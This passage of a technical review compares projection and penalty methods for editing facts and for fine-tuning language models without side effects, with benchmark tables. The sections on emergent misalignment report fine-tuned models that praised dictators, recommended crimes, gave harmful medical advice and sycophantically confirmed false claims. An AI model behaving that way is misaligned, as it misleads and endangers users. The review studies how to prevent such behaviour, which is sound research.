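Yang and colleagues tested AlphaEdit's components on 975 CounterFact edits in batches of 100. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, only a few dozen of the 14,336 key directions had eigenvalues above the default threshold, so the projector was close to the identity matrix and left most directions untouched. Those few dozen directions can still hold much of the keys' energy, so their small number alone does not prove that the projector has no effect. There is stronger evidence that it has little effect, because switching it off at the same λ barely changed efficacy, generalisation or specificity over most of the range they tested.

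Changing the size penalty λ had a much larger effect. At λ = 0.00001, the updates grew by many orders of magnitude as editing went on, and all three scores collapsed. At 0.0001 the updates had large spikes, and from 0.001 upward they were stable. Within that stable range, λ made little difference. The average of the three scores on Llama-3 stayed between 87.7 and 88.5 percent as λ went from 1 to 0.001. The penalty therefore helps mainly by preventing runaway growth in the updates.

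Yang and colleagues also lowered the eigenvalue threshold so that the projector removed more directions. Specificity improved, but efficacy and generalisation fell sharply. The removed directions contained information about the new facts as well as the old ones, so removing them also removed more of each edit.

The projector may still have a small benefit when λ is low. At λ = 0.001, specificity was 75.0 percent with AlphaEdit and 72.2 percent with the same objective without the projector. Efficacy was 99.9 percent in both cases, and generalisation differed by 0.3 points. These are single runs, but specificity varied by about 0.3 points when Yang and colleagues repeated AlphaEdit with three different edit orders at λ = 1.

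Results from GPT2-XL also suggest that the projector can matter. *FedAlphaEdit* (Sugawara and Okada, 2026) made 5,000 edits in a single round. Specificity was 64.4 percent for both AlphaEdit and MEMIT, even though about 7 percent of the energy of MEMIT's update lay in directions that AlphaEdit excludes. Edit success was 97.1 percent for AlphaEdit and 90.8 percent for MEMIT, but the two methods again use different penalties, so it is hard to attribute this difference to the projector.

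Their work on combining edits from several organisations provides a closer comparison. Ten simulated clients calculated MEMIT edits separately, and a server merged them into one update. Projecting the merged update raised specificity from 64.3 to 71.9 percent but lowered edit success from 90.8 to 82.5 percent, the same trade-off that AlphaEdit's stricter threshold produced. The projection shortened the update by only about 4 percent, so the change in direction probably explains most of the difference.

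### Protecting predictions instead of activations

AlphaEdit protects activations, so it also blocks changes that would not affect the model's predictions. CrispEdit, the K-FAC method from Ikram and colleagues, removes only the high-curvature part of each gradient, to which the predictions are sensitive. It trains five layers by gradient descent and does not need to locate the subject of each fact first.

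The exact activation constraint is provably stricter than the exact curvature constraint, but this does not mean that AlphaEdit is too strict in practice. Ikram and colleagues note that AlphaEdit has to loosen its definition of the free directions, because the exact constraint would leave too little room for edits. The looser definition allows leakage. It can become so loose that the projector is close to the identity, as in Yang and colleagues' results, and removes little of the update.

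Ikram and colleagues made 3,000 ZsRE edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The model wrote its answers freely, and another language model judged whether they were correct. This test is harder than comparing the probabilities of two answers. The table also gives scores on MMLU, GSM8K (mathematics problems) and IFEval (instruction following), all in percent. It includes Adam-NSCL, the activation-based method from continual learning.

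| Method | Edits correct, with a question-answering prompt | Edits correct, question alone | MMLU | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 2.1 | 2.9 | 69.5 | 73.5 | 69.3 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 46.8 | 9.9 | 69.3 | 50.0 | 45.0 |
| Adam-NSCL | 16.6 | 1.9 | 69.2 | 39.5 | 29.6 |
| AlphaEdit | 70.1 | 48.1 | 52.7 | 45.5 | 47.7 |
| CrispEdit | 80.5 | 57.4 | 69.5 | 76.0 | 67.9 |

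CrispEdit preserved general ability far better than AlphaEdit, by margins too large to be chance even with only 200 questions per test. It also took about 4 minutes, compared with more than 7 hours for AlphaEdit. But AlphaEdit's edits sometimes worked better. When the model received only the question, AlphaEdit got 50.5 percent of CounterFact edits right and CrispEdit got 38.4 percent. On WikiBigEdit, a set of facts from Wikidata, AlphaEdit scored 73.9 percent and CrispEdit scored 28.4 percent.

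The comparison does not isolate the choice of protected directions, because CrispEdit trains layers 19 to 23 by gradient descent, while AlphaEdit calculates edits to earlier layers. In Ikram and colleagues' experiment, editing without the projection caused serious damage, which is stronger evidence for projection than the AlphaEdit ablations provide. However, the experiment did not match the size of the updates, so some of the damage may have come from larger weight changes. CrispEdit projects the gradient before passing it to Adam, whose updates can still move the weights in protected directions.

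### Projection or a weighted penalty

Yang and colleagues object that a hard projection discards everything along a protected direction, including whatever the edit needs. Their method, FisherEdit, keeps the history term but replaces the projector with a penalty

λ Σᵢⱼ FᵢⱼΔᵢⱼ²,

where Fᵢⱼ measures how sensitive the model's loss is to weight Wᵢⱼ. They estimate it by averaging the squared gradient for that weight over 1,000 MMLU questions. Changes to sensitive weights cost more, but no direction is completely off limits.

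This penalty also has a weakness, because it treats each weight separately. If the gradient of a preserved output is (1,1), the output is equally sensitive to both weights, so the penalty is the same for the harmless change (1,−1) as for (1,1), the direction that changes the output fastest. A projection removes (1,1) and keeps (1,−1). K-FAC can also capture many such relationships between weights.

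On Llama-3, FisherEdit's gain over AlphaEdit was small. Over three runs at AlphaEdit's default λ of 1, FisherEdit scored 92.7 percent on generalisation, compared with AlphaEdit's 90.2, but their specificity was nearly the same, at 73.9 and 73.8 percent. In single runs with λ = 0.001 for both methods, FisherEdit's specificity was 75.7 percent, less than a point above AlphaEdit's. The advantage was larger on Qwen2.5-7B, where FisherEdit averaged 79.2 percent over the three scores and AlphaEdit reached 77.3 at its best λ. Llama-3 also retained more of its performance on tests of coding and difficult science questions after editing with FisherEdit than with AlphaEdit.

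The objection to hard projection is well supported for AlphaEdit, where a stricter projector clearly blocked edits. It is weaker for CrispEdit, which made most edits successfully when given a question-answering prompt and kept general ability almost intact. CrispEdit therefore has the stronger evidence for preserving general ability, but only a direct comparison on the same layers and facts would show whether its hard cut-off is better than FisherEdit's soft penalty.

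### Testing with the projector removed

The way to find out what a projector contributes is to run the same method without it, keeping the layers, facts, order of edits and history term the same. Using the same λ is not enough, because λ affects projected and unprojected edits differently. In the two-weight example, setting λ to 1 gives these results:

| | Length of edit | Share of the intended change made | Change in preserved output |
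|---|---|---|---|
| With projector | 0.47 | 67% | 0 |
| Without projector | 0.29 | 91% | 0.36 |

The projected edit leaves the old output unchanged, but it is longer and stores less of the new fact. Multiplying the unprojected edit by 0.73 would make the same share of the intended change as the projected edit and reduce the change in the old output to 0.27. Choosing a better direction clearly helps in this example, but comparing the edits without this scaling overstates the benefit.

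A fair test therefore varies λ for both versions and records efficacy, specificity, general ability and the length of the total weight change, ‖Δ‖. If the projected version preserves more at the same length and efficacy, the directions it avoids explain the advantage. If the advantage disappears once the lengths match, a size penalty would be a simpler way to get the same benefit. The test should include freely generated answers, because a model can give the right answer a higher probability than one alternative and still fail to generate it.

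## Fine-tuning for one behaviour without changing others

A fact edit targets a single answer, but fine-tuning for a behaviour such as refusing harmful requests changes how a model answers whole classes of prompts. Safety training can reduce a model's general ability, and training on a narrow or harmless-looking task can damage its safe behaviour. Projection has mostly succeeded in limiting the loss of general ability, but its results in protecting safe behaviour are mixed and depend on what researchers project.

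### Protecting general ability with loss gradients

Sun and colleagues, who measured the alignment tax described at the start, developed Orthogonal Gradient Projection for Safety Alignment (OGPSA) to reduce it. The method works as follows:

1. Choose about 200 examples each from two sets of general data, one representing helpfulness and the other truthfulness.
2. Compute an average loss gradient on a batch from each set, and turn the two gradients into a basis U.
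3. Replace each safety gradient g with g − UUᵀg.
4. Recompute U every 30 steps in supervised fine-tuning, or every 5 steps in preference training with DPO.

The protected subspace therefore has only two dimensions out of more than 7 billion. Sun and colleagues trained two models on 10,000 safety examples, using supervised fine-tuning, DPO, or both in sequence. The table gives scores in percent for training with both methods. StrongReject and WildChat test safety, and the other columns test general ability. The general-data version mixes in 10,000 ordinary instructions and answers.

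| Model | Training | StrongReject | WildChat | SimpleQA | IFEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 44.8 | 16.0 | 3.3 | 64.3 | 73.5 |
| | Safety data only | 95.5 | 65.8 | 0.5 | 51.9 | 72.1 |
| | With general data | 73.2 | 35.2 | 3.5 | 56.9 | 70.9 |
| | With OGPSA | 97.1 | 63.6 | 3.0 | 64.0 | 70.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 56.6 | 15.8 | 1.9 | 67.3 | 71.1 |
| | Safety data only | 99.9 | 59.4 | 0.3 | 43.3 | 69.0 |
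| | With general data | 75.7 | 17.6 | 4.1 | 59.2 | 66.7 |
| | With OGPSA | 94.5 | 45.8 | 3.3 | 57.7 | 70.0 |

OGPSA's clearest benefit is on IFEval, the instruction-following test, where it raised the score in all six combinations of model and training method. However, it lowered the StrongReject score in four of the six, so it preserved some ability by sacrificing safety.

Sun and colleagues summarise ten benchmarks by averaging each score's percentage change from the original model. On this measure, OGPSA raised the gain from 34.0 to 42.7 percent for Qwen and from 19.7 to 33.0 percent for Llama. But SimpleQA scores are so low that small changes in them dominate the average, so the individual scores are better evidence. Qwen's rise from 0.53 to 3.03 percent on SimpleQA accounts for 7.5 of the 8.8 points, and Llama's rise from 0.28 to 3.28 percent accounts for more than its entire improvement.

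The helpfulness and truthfulness directions both matter. In DPO training on Qwen, protecting only helpfulness left SimpleQA at 1.9 percent, compared with 1.6 percent without projection. Protecting only truthfulness raised it to 3.2 percent but lowered IFEval from 63.2 to 61.7. With both protected, SimpleQA was 3.4 percent and IFEval was 63.4.

The basis also has to be updated during training. When Sun and colleagues never recomputed it, SimpleQA stayed at 1.5 percent, the same as without projection. Recomputing it every two steps raised StrongReject from 63.6 to 80.6 percent but lowered IFEval to 59.9. As with GU in unlearning, the first-order theory does not predict the StrongReject gain, so something else must contribute, perhaps a change in how the safety training generalises.

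In supervised fine-tuning on Qwen, OGPSA did better on SimpleQA than GPM, the continual-learning method that protects layer inputs (3.6 percent compared with 1.1 percent). Their StrongReject scores were within a point of each other. Training took 2 hours 56 minutes with OGPSA, compared with 1 hour 49 minutes on safety data alone and 4 hours 5 minutes on safety data mixed with general data.

### Projecting reinforcement-learning updates

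In *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) protect activations during reinforcement learning. Their method, NSPO, builds on GRPO and uses a safety classifier to score the sampled answers. Before training, they run 1,000 examples of common-sense questions, mathematics and code through the original model and compute the eigenvectors of the covariance of each layer's inputs. During training, they replace each weight matrix's gradient G with GÛÛᵀ, where the columns of Û are the eigenvectors with eigenvalues of at most 0.0005.

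Standard GRPO limits side effects with a penalty on KL divergence, which measures how far the model's answer probabilities have moved from those of the original model. NSPO drops this penalty because it also pulls the model back towards the original model's unsafe answers.

Niu and colleagues trained on 11,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF. The table compares NSPO with W-DOOR and BFPO, two earlier methods that also train on general data. The HarmBench and SORRY-Bench columns show the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded, so lower is better. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to reference answers.

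| Model | Method | HarmBench | SORRY-Bench | MMLU | GSM8K | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 7.5 | 34.2 | 63.8 | 75.4 | 96.2 |
| | W-DOOR | 2.8 | 30.5 | 62.5 | 71.1 | 91.6 |
| | BFPO | 4.2 | 29.7 | 64.0 | 78.3 | 97.2 |
| | NSPO | 0.2 | 16.8 | 63.6 | 76.4 | 93.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 13.8 | 41.9 | 71.7 | 81.7 | 94.4 |
| | W-DOOR | 0.5 | 15.0 | 70.3 | 57.9 | 76.0 |
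| | BFPO | 11.3 | 34.3 | 71.7 | 83.9 | 95.2 |
| | NSPO | 0.5 | 19.5 | 71.7 | 82.0 | 94.3 |

On Qwen, NSPO made the model nearly as safe as W-DOOR did, without W-DOOR's 24-point loss in mathematics. NSPO's largest drop in general ability was about 3 points, on AlpacaEval with Llama. However, none of the 14 benchmarks directly tests whether the model now refuses harmless requests, one of the side effects Niu and colleagues set out to avoid.

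They also ran GRPO with the KL penalty, with no constraint, and with the projection alone. Unconstrained training made the models safe but badly damaged their general ability. The penalty preserved ability but lost much of the safety gain, while the projection largely kept both. This is strong evidence for projection because the rest of the training stayed the same, although they report the penalty at only one strength. The projection also added little time to each training step. On Llama, a step took 85 seconds with the projection, 81 with no constraint and 108 with the penalty.

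Safety still traded off against ability. Building the projector from 2,000 examples instead of 500 preserved more ability but reduced safety, because a larger sample leaves fewer free directions. Raising the eigenvalue threshold had the opposite effect.

### Keeping reasoning ability

Fine-tuning can also erase skills that a model gained in earlier reinforcement learning. Null-Basis LoRA, the method from Fang and colleagues whose free directions came up earlier, writes the weight change as

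ΔW = BCNᵀ,

where the columns of N span the input directions that mathematical reasoning hardly uses. Training adjusts B and C but never N, so every update stays within the free directions whatever the optimizer does.

Two models were each trained separately on eight sets of common-sense questions and one tool-use task. The table gives average accuracy on these new tasks and on the mathematics each model had learned before.

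| Method | 3B, new tasks | 3B, mathematics | 1.5B, new tasks | 1.5B, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | – | 63.8% | – | 80.1% |
| LoRA | 84.7% | 13.9% | 79.8% | 16.7% |
| LoRA-Null | 83.6% | 55.0% | 74.2% | 60.0% |
| LoRA with replay | 84.5% | 60.9% | 72.0% | 61.2% |
| Adam-NSCL | 83.9% | 63.3% | 72.1% | 78.8% |
| Null-Basis LoRA | 84.6% | 63.2% | 79.2% | 80.0% |

LoRA-Null starts from directions that the old activations hardly use but then trains freely. It lost 9 points of mathematical accuracy on the larger model and 20 on the smaller one, so constraining only the starting point works less well than keeping the constraint throughout training. Adam-NSCL projects every gradient of the full model. On the larger model, it preserved mathematics about as well as Null-Basis LoRA but took 6.3 times as long to train and used about twice the memory. On the smaller model,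 Adam-NSCL and replay have low new-task averages mainly because both almost completely failed at tool use.

The collapse under plain LoRA, which projection prevented, may partly reflect a change in answering style. After training on tool use, the larger model still solved 58.2 percent of the mathematics problems, but after training on common-sense questions it solved between 0 and 24.5 percent. It may have learned from those questions to answer briefly instead of working through the problem.

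### Emergent misalignment

Training on a narrow task can change a model's behaviour far outside that task. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples becomes broadly harmful. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) recounts how Betley and colleagues discovered this by training a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked about other subjects. It gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time on eight selected questions and 6 percent on a broader set of 48. When Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared.

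Fine-tuning can cause unwanted side effects even when the training data looks harmless. In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues trained Gemma-2b-it to find greatest common divisors. In some examples, the user proposed an answer, which was always correct, and asked the model to confirm it. The model became better at mathematics but also more sycophantic, confirming false statements about capital cities and medicine even when it could give the right answer.

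### Seven methods compared

Azarbal and colleagues compared seven ways of limiting such side effects in the sycophancy experiment and in one on harmful medical advice. In the medical experiment, they wanted Qwen3-8B to give bad medical advice while staying aligned on everything else. They had about 300 examples of helpful and harmless answers to represent the behaviour they wanted to keep. In the sycophancy experiment, they had only examples of the assistant correcting users about capital cities.

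The methods were:

- mixing the alignment examples into the training data, in some runs with extra weight;
- a KL penalty on the alignment examples;
- a penalty on changes to the model's activations for those examples;
- gradient projection;
- DPO on aligned and misaligned answers;
- Safe LoRA, which projects LoRA updates onto a subspace derived from the weight difference between a base model and its aligned version;
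- O-LoRA, which learns the task and the alignment data in perpendicular low-rank subspaces.

Most of these methods have an adjustable strength, so Azarbal and colleagues plotted task performance against alignment at different settings. In the medical experiment, every gain in alignment came with some loss of the trained behaviour. The KL penalty and DPO gave the best trade-offs, ahead of projection. Simply mixing in the alignment data slightly reduced alignment, and giving that data more weight improved alignment but reduced task performance.

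In the sycophancy experiment, gradient projection achieved the best balance of the methods tested between changing the target behaviour and preserving others, ahead of the KL penalty. Gradient projection appears as a single point because it has no adjustable strength setting. Its lead is tentative because the confidence intervals were wide even with six training runs per method.

Mixing and the KL penalty use the same alignment examples in different ways. Mixing, a form of replay, trains the model to reproduce the example answers. Because the model did not write those answers, it can learn their style without keeping its general behaviour. The KL penalty keeps the model's own probabilities on the example prompts close to their original values. For a small weight change Δθ, the penalty is approximately ½ΔθᵀFΔθ, where F is the Fisher matrix for the alignment examples. It therefore discourages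 movement along the directions that a Fisher-based projection would block, but it is computed from actual changes in the outputs and does not need a fixed basis.

The projection was also a weak version of the method. It removed only the component along the average alignment gradient, then passed the result to the optimizer. As earlier examples showed, opposing gradients can cancel in an average, and an optimizer such as Adam can reintroduce the removed component. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about projections that protect many directions and constrain the final update.

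The choice of alignment data mattered for every method. To prevent sycophancy about common divisors, the data had to include examples on that subject. Examples from more distant subjects did not help.

### Activations, activation gradients and weight gradients

Projection can also remove an unwanted direction instead of protecting a useful one. To find such directions in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, Nadaf gave the model identical answers under two descriptions of the speaker, one reckless and one cautious. The average difference between the resulting activations depends on the described speaker, not on the answer's content. The main directions of these differences form what Nadaf calls a persona subspace.

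Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while removing this subspace from the activations at every step. The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7 percent to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same rank left it at 27.5 percent. But when Nadaf instead projected the original subspace out of the weight gradients, the share was 26.6 percent, compared with 26.7 percent without projection.

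Experiments on another method seem to conflict with this result. Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning (CAFT) finds interpretable directions in a model's activations, such as one that responds to text about crime or violence, and removes them during training. It reduced emergent misalignment by a factor of 18 in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and by a factor of 6 in a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, and both still learned to write insecure code. CAFT changes both activations and gradients, and further experiments tested these changes separately. In one model, removing the directions from the activations while letting gradients flow through them did not help, but removing them only from the gradients recovered most of the benefit. In the other, changing the activations alone worked almost as well as the full method.

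The two sets of experiments used different kinds of gradient. Let h be the activation vector that a transformer's layers read from and add to. Suppose a matrix W adds Wx to h, where x is its input, and let δ be the gradient of the loss with respect to h. The gradient for W is δxᵀ. If U is a basis for the unwanted directions and P = I − UUᵀ, there are three possible projections:

- *Activations.* Training replaces h with Ph. Later layers cannot read the unwanted component, and the gradient that flows back through h has no such component either.
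- *Activation gradients.* Training leaves h alone but replaces δ with Pδ before passing it back. Later layers can still read the unwanted component, but earlier weights receive no signal through h to change it.
- *Weight gradients.* Training replaces δxᵀ with Pδxᵀ for W only. The full δ still flows back to earlier layers, which can change x.

To first order, the unwanted part of the layer's output changes by

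Uᵀ(ΔW x + W Δx).

Projecting the weight gradient removes the first term but not the second. For example, let W be the identity matrix and x = (1,1), with h = Wx = (1,1). Suppose the model's output is h₁ + h₂, the target is 3, and the unwanted direction is h₁. Training can change both W and x. With a loss of half the squared error and a learning rate of 0.1, an ordinary step raises h₁ to 1.32. Projecting only the gradient for W still lets h₁ rise to 1.1, because x₁ grows. Projecting δ before it reaches either W or x leaves h₁ at 1.

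CAFT's gradient-only version projected activation gradients, while Nadaf projected weight gradients, which could explain why the results differ. Nadaf applied the projection to both types of matrix trained in that run, but changes in other directions could still become changes in the persona direction as they pass through later layers.

Other differences between the experiments could also matter. Nadaf trained seven types of matrix when projecting activations but only two when projecting weight gradients. In models already trained on bad advice, the persona subspace accounted for only 0.3 percent of the weight change. When Nadaf instead blocked updates along directions taken from those models' weight changes, the share of misaligned answers fell slightly, from 22.6 to 20.9 percent. A proper test would apply all three projections to the same model, matrices and directions.

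OGPSA and NSPO protect measured general abilities, while Nadaf tried to prevent one kind of change without restricting others. Nadaf's failure with weight gradients is therefore not evidence against either method.

Removing the persona subspace from the activations had a serious drawback, because it also stopped the model from learning to give the bad advice. Nadaf's measure of this narrow behaviour fell from 0.902 to zero. This measure uses the same alignment ratings as the main result, so the two are not independent, but the experiment still does not show that projection can separate the narrow behaviour from the broad one. The CAFT results suggest that some separation is possible, at least for insecure code.

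A penalty can be more selective than removal. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each activation as a combination of a few features from a large set, to find 20 features in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that could both cause and repair misalignment. During fine-tuning, they penalised changes to these features only in the harmful direction. Averaged over six kinds of bad data, this cut misalignment by 93 percent and reduced the trained behaviour by about 4 percent, a better trade-off than a KL penalty gave.

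But misalignment gradually returned when training continued for more epochs. Freezing every layer after the penalised one did not prevent this. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu searched the model again, they found new features in the same layer that could cause misalignment, and penalising these as well kept misalignment lower. The original features covered only part of the relevant subspace, so longer training brought misalignment back through the rest of it.

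### Whether safety has directions of its own

Projection works best when safety and general ability depend on different directions. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (Kim, Won and colleagues, 2026) cites analyses of weights and activations that found substantial overlap between the two. As in unlearning, projection is still possible when they overlap, but it involves a trade-off between them.

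Kim and colleagues also tested how well freezing part of a model preserves its safety. They fine-tuned a safety-trained Llama-2-7B on a new task and scored its harmful behaviour under four kinds of attack, with lower scores meaning safer behaviour.

| Weights frozen | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 53.8 |
| 10% most relevant to safety | 34.0 |
| 30% | 21.4 |
| 50% | 18.4 |
| 10% after a change of basis | 14.7 |

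For the last row, they rewrote each matrix W as WU, where the columns of U are the main directions of the activations for harmful requests and refusals. They then froze the 10 percent of entries in WU to which the safety loss was most sensitive. This worked better than freezing half the original weights. Safety in this model is therefore spread over many individual weights but concentrated in fewer directions. The experiment does not show whether general abilities also use those directions.

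Nadaf's results give one case where overlap was not a serious obstacle. The persona subspace overlapped with a direction associated with ordinary assistant behaviour, at an average cosine of 0.565. When Nadaf removed this shared part from the subspace and repeated the activation experiment, misalignment still fell to zero.

### A lower bound on spillover

Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, in *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, prove that ordinary fine-tuning on a few examples must change a model's other outputs when the two sets of gradients overlap enough. They define spillover as half the average squared change in the outputs on retained data. For a small weight change Δ, this is approximately

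½ΔᵀKΔ,

where K is the average of JᵀJ over the retained data and the rows of J are the output gradients.

Gradient descent on the new examples moves the weights almost entirely within the span of those examples' output gradients. Let γ² be the smallest value of vᵀKv for any unit direction v in that span. If γ is above zero, every direction that gradient descent can use changes the retained outputs. To correct an initial error of size ‖r‖, the weights must also move at least ‖r‖/σ, where σ is the largest singular value of the matrix of new output gradients. For a linear model, these two facts give

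spillover ≥ ½(γ‖r‖/σ)².

Awasthi and colleagues extend this to nonlinear models, with a different constant, under the condition that the gradients change little during fine-tuning.

In the two-weight model from the start, the retained input is (1,1), and the new input is (3,1) with an error of 1. With γ² = 1.6 and σ² = 10, the bound is 0.08. Ordinary gradient descent reaches exactly this value, because it changes the retained output by 0.4. Projection corrects the same error without spillover. The bound does not rule this out, because projection moves the weights along (1,−1), which is outside the span of the new gradient.

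The theorem therefore supports controlling the direction of an update, and Awasthi and colleagues recommend methods that do so. Projection cannot avoid spillover if the retained gradients span every direction that could correct the new error. If they span some directions only weakly, a small amount of spillover remains. In the example, if the retained data also give the direction (1,−1) an eigenvalue of 0.02 in K, the projected update causes spillover of 0.005, compared with 0.08 from ordinary training.

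The bound weakens as the number of fine-tuning examples grows, because γ depends on the least overlapping direction in their span. The bound also includes every change in the outputs, even improvements, so spillover is not necessarily harmful.

Experiments with linear models and a small attention network support the theory. Awasthi and colleagues varied how many input directions the new and retained data shared, and spillover rose with the overlap. Penalizing distance from the starting weights made the updates much smaller, but high overlap still caused large spillover. None of the experiments used a language model, so they do not show how much of emergent misalignment such overlap explains.
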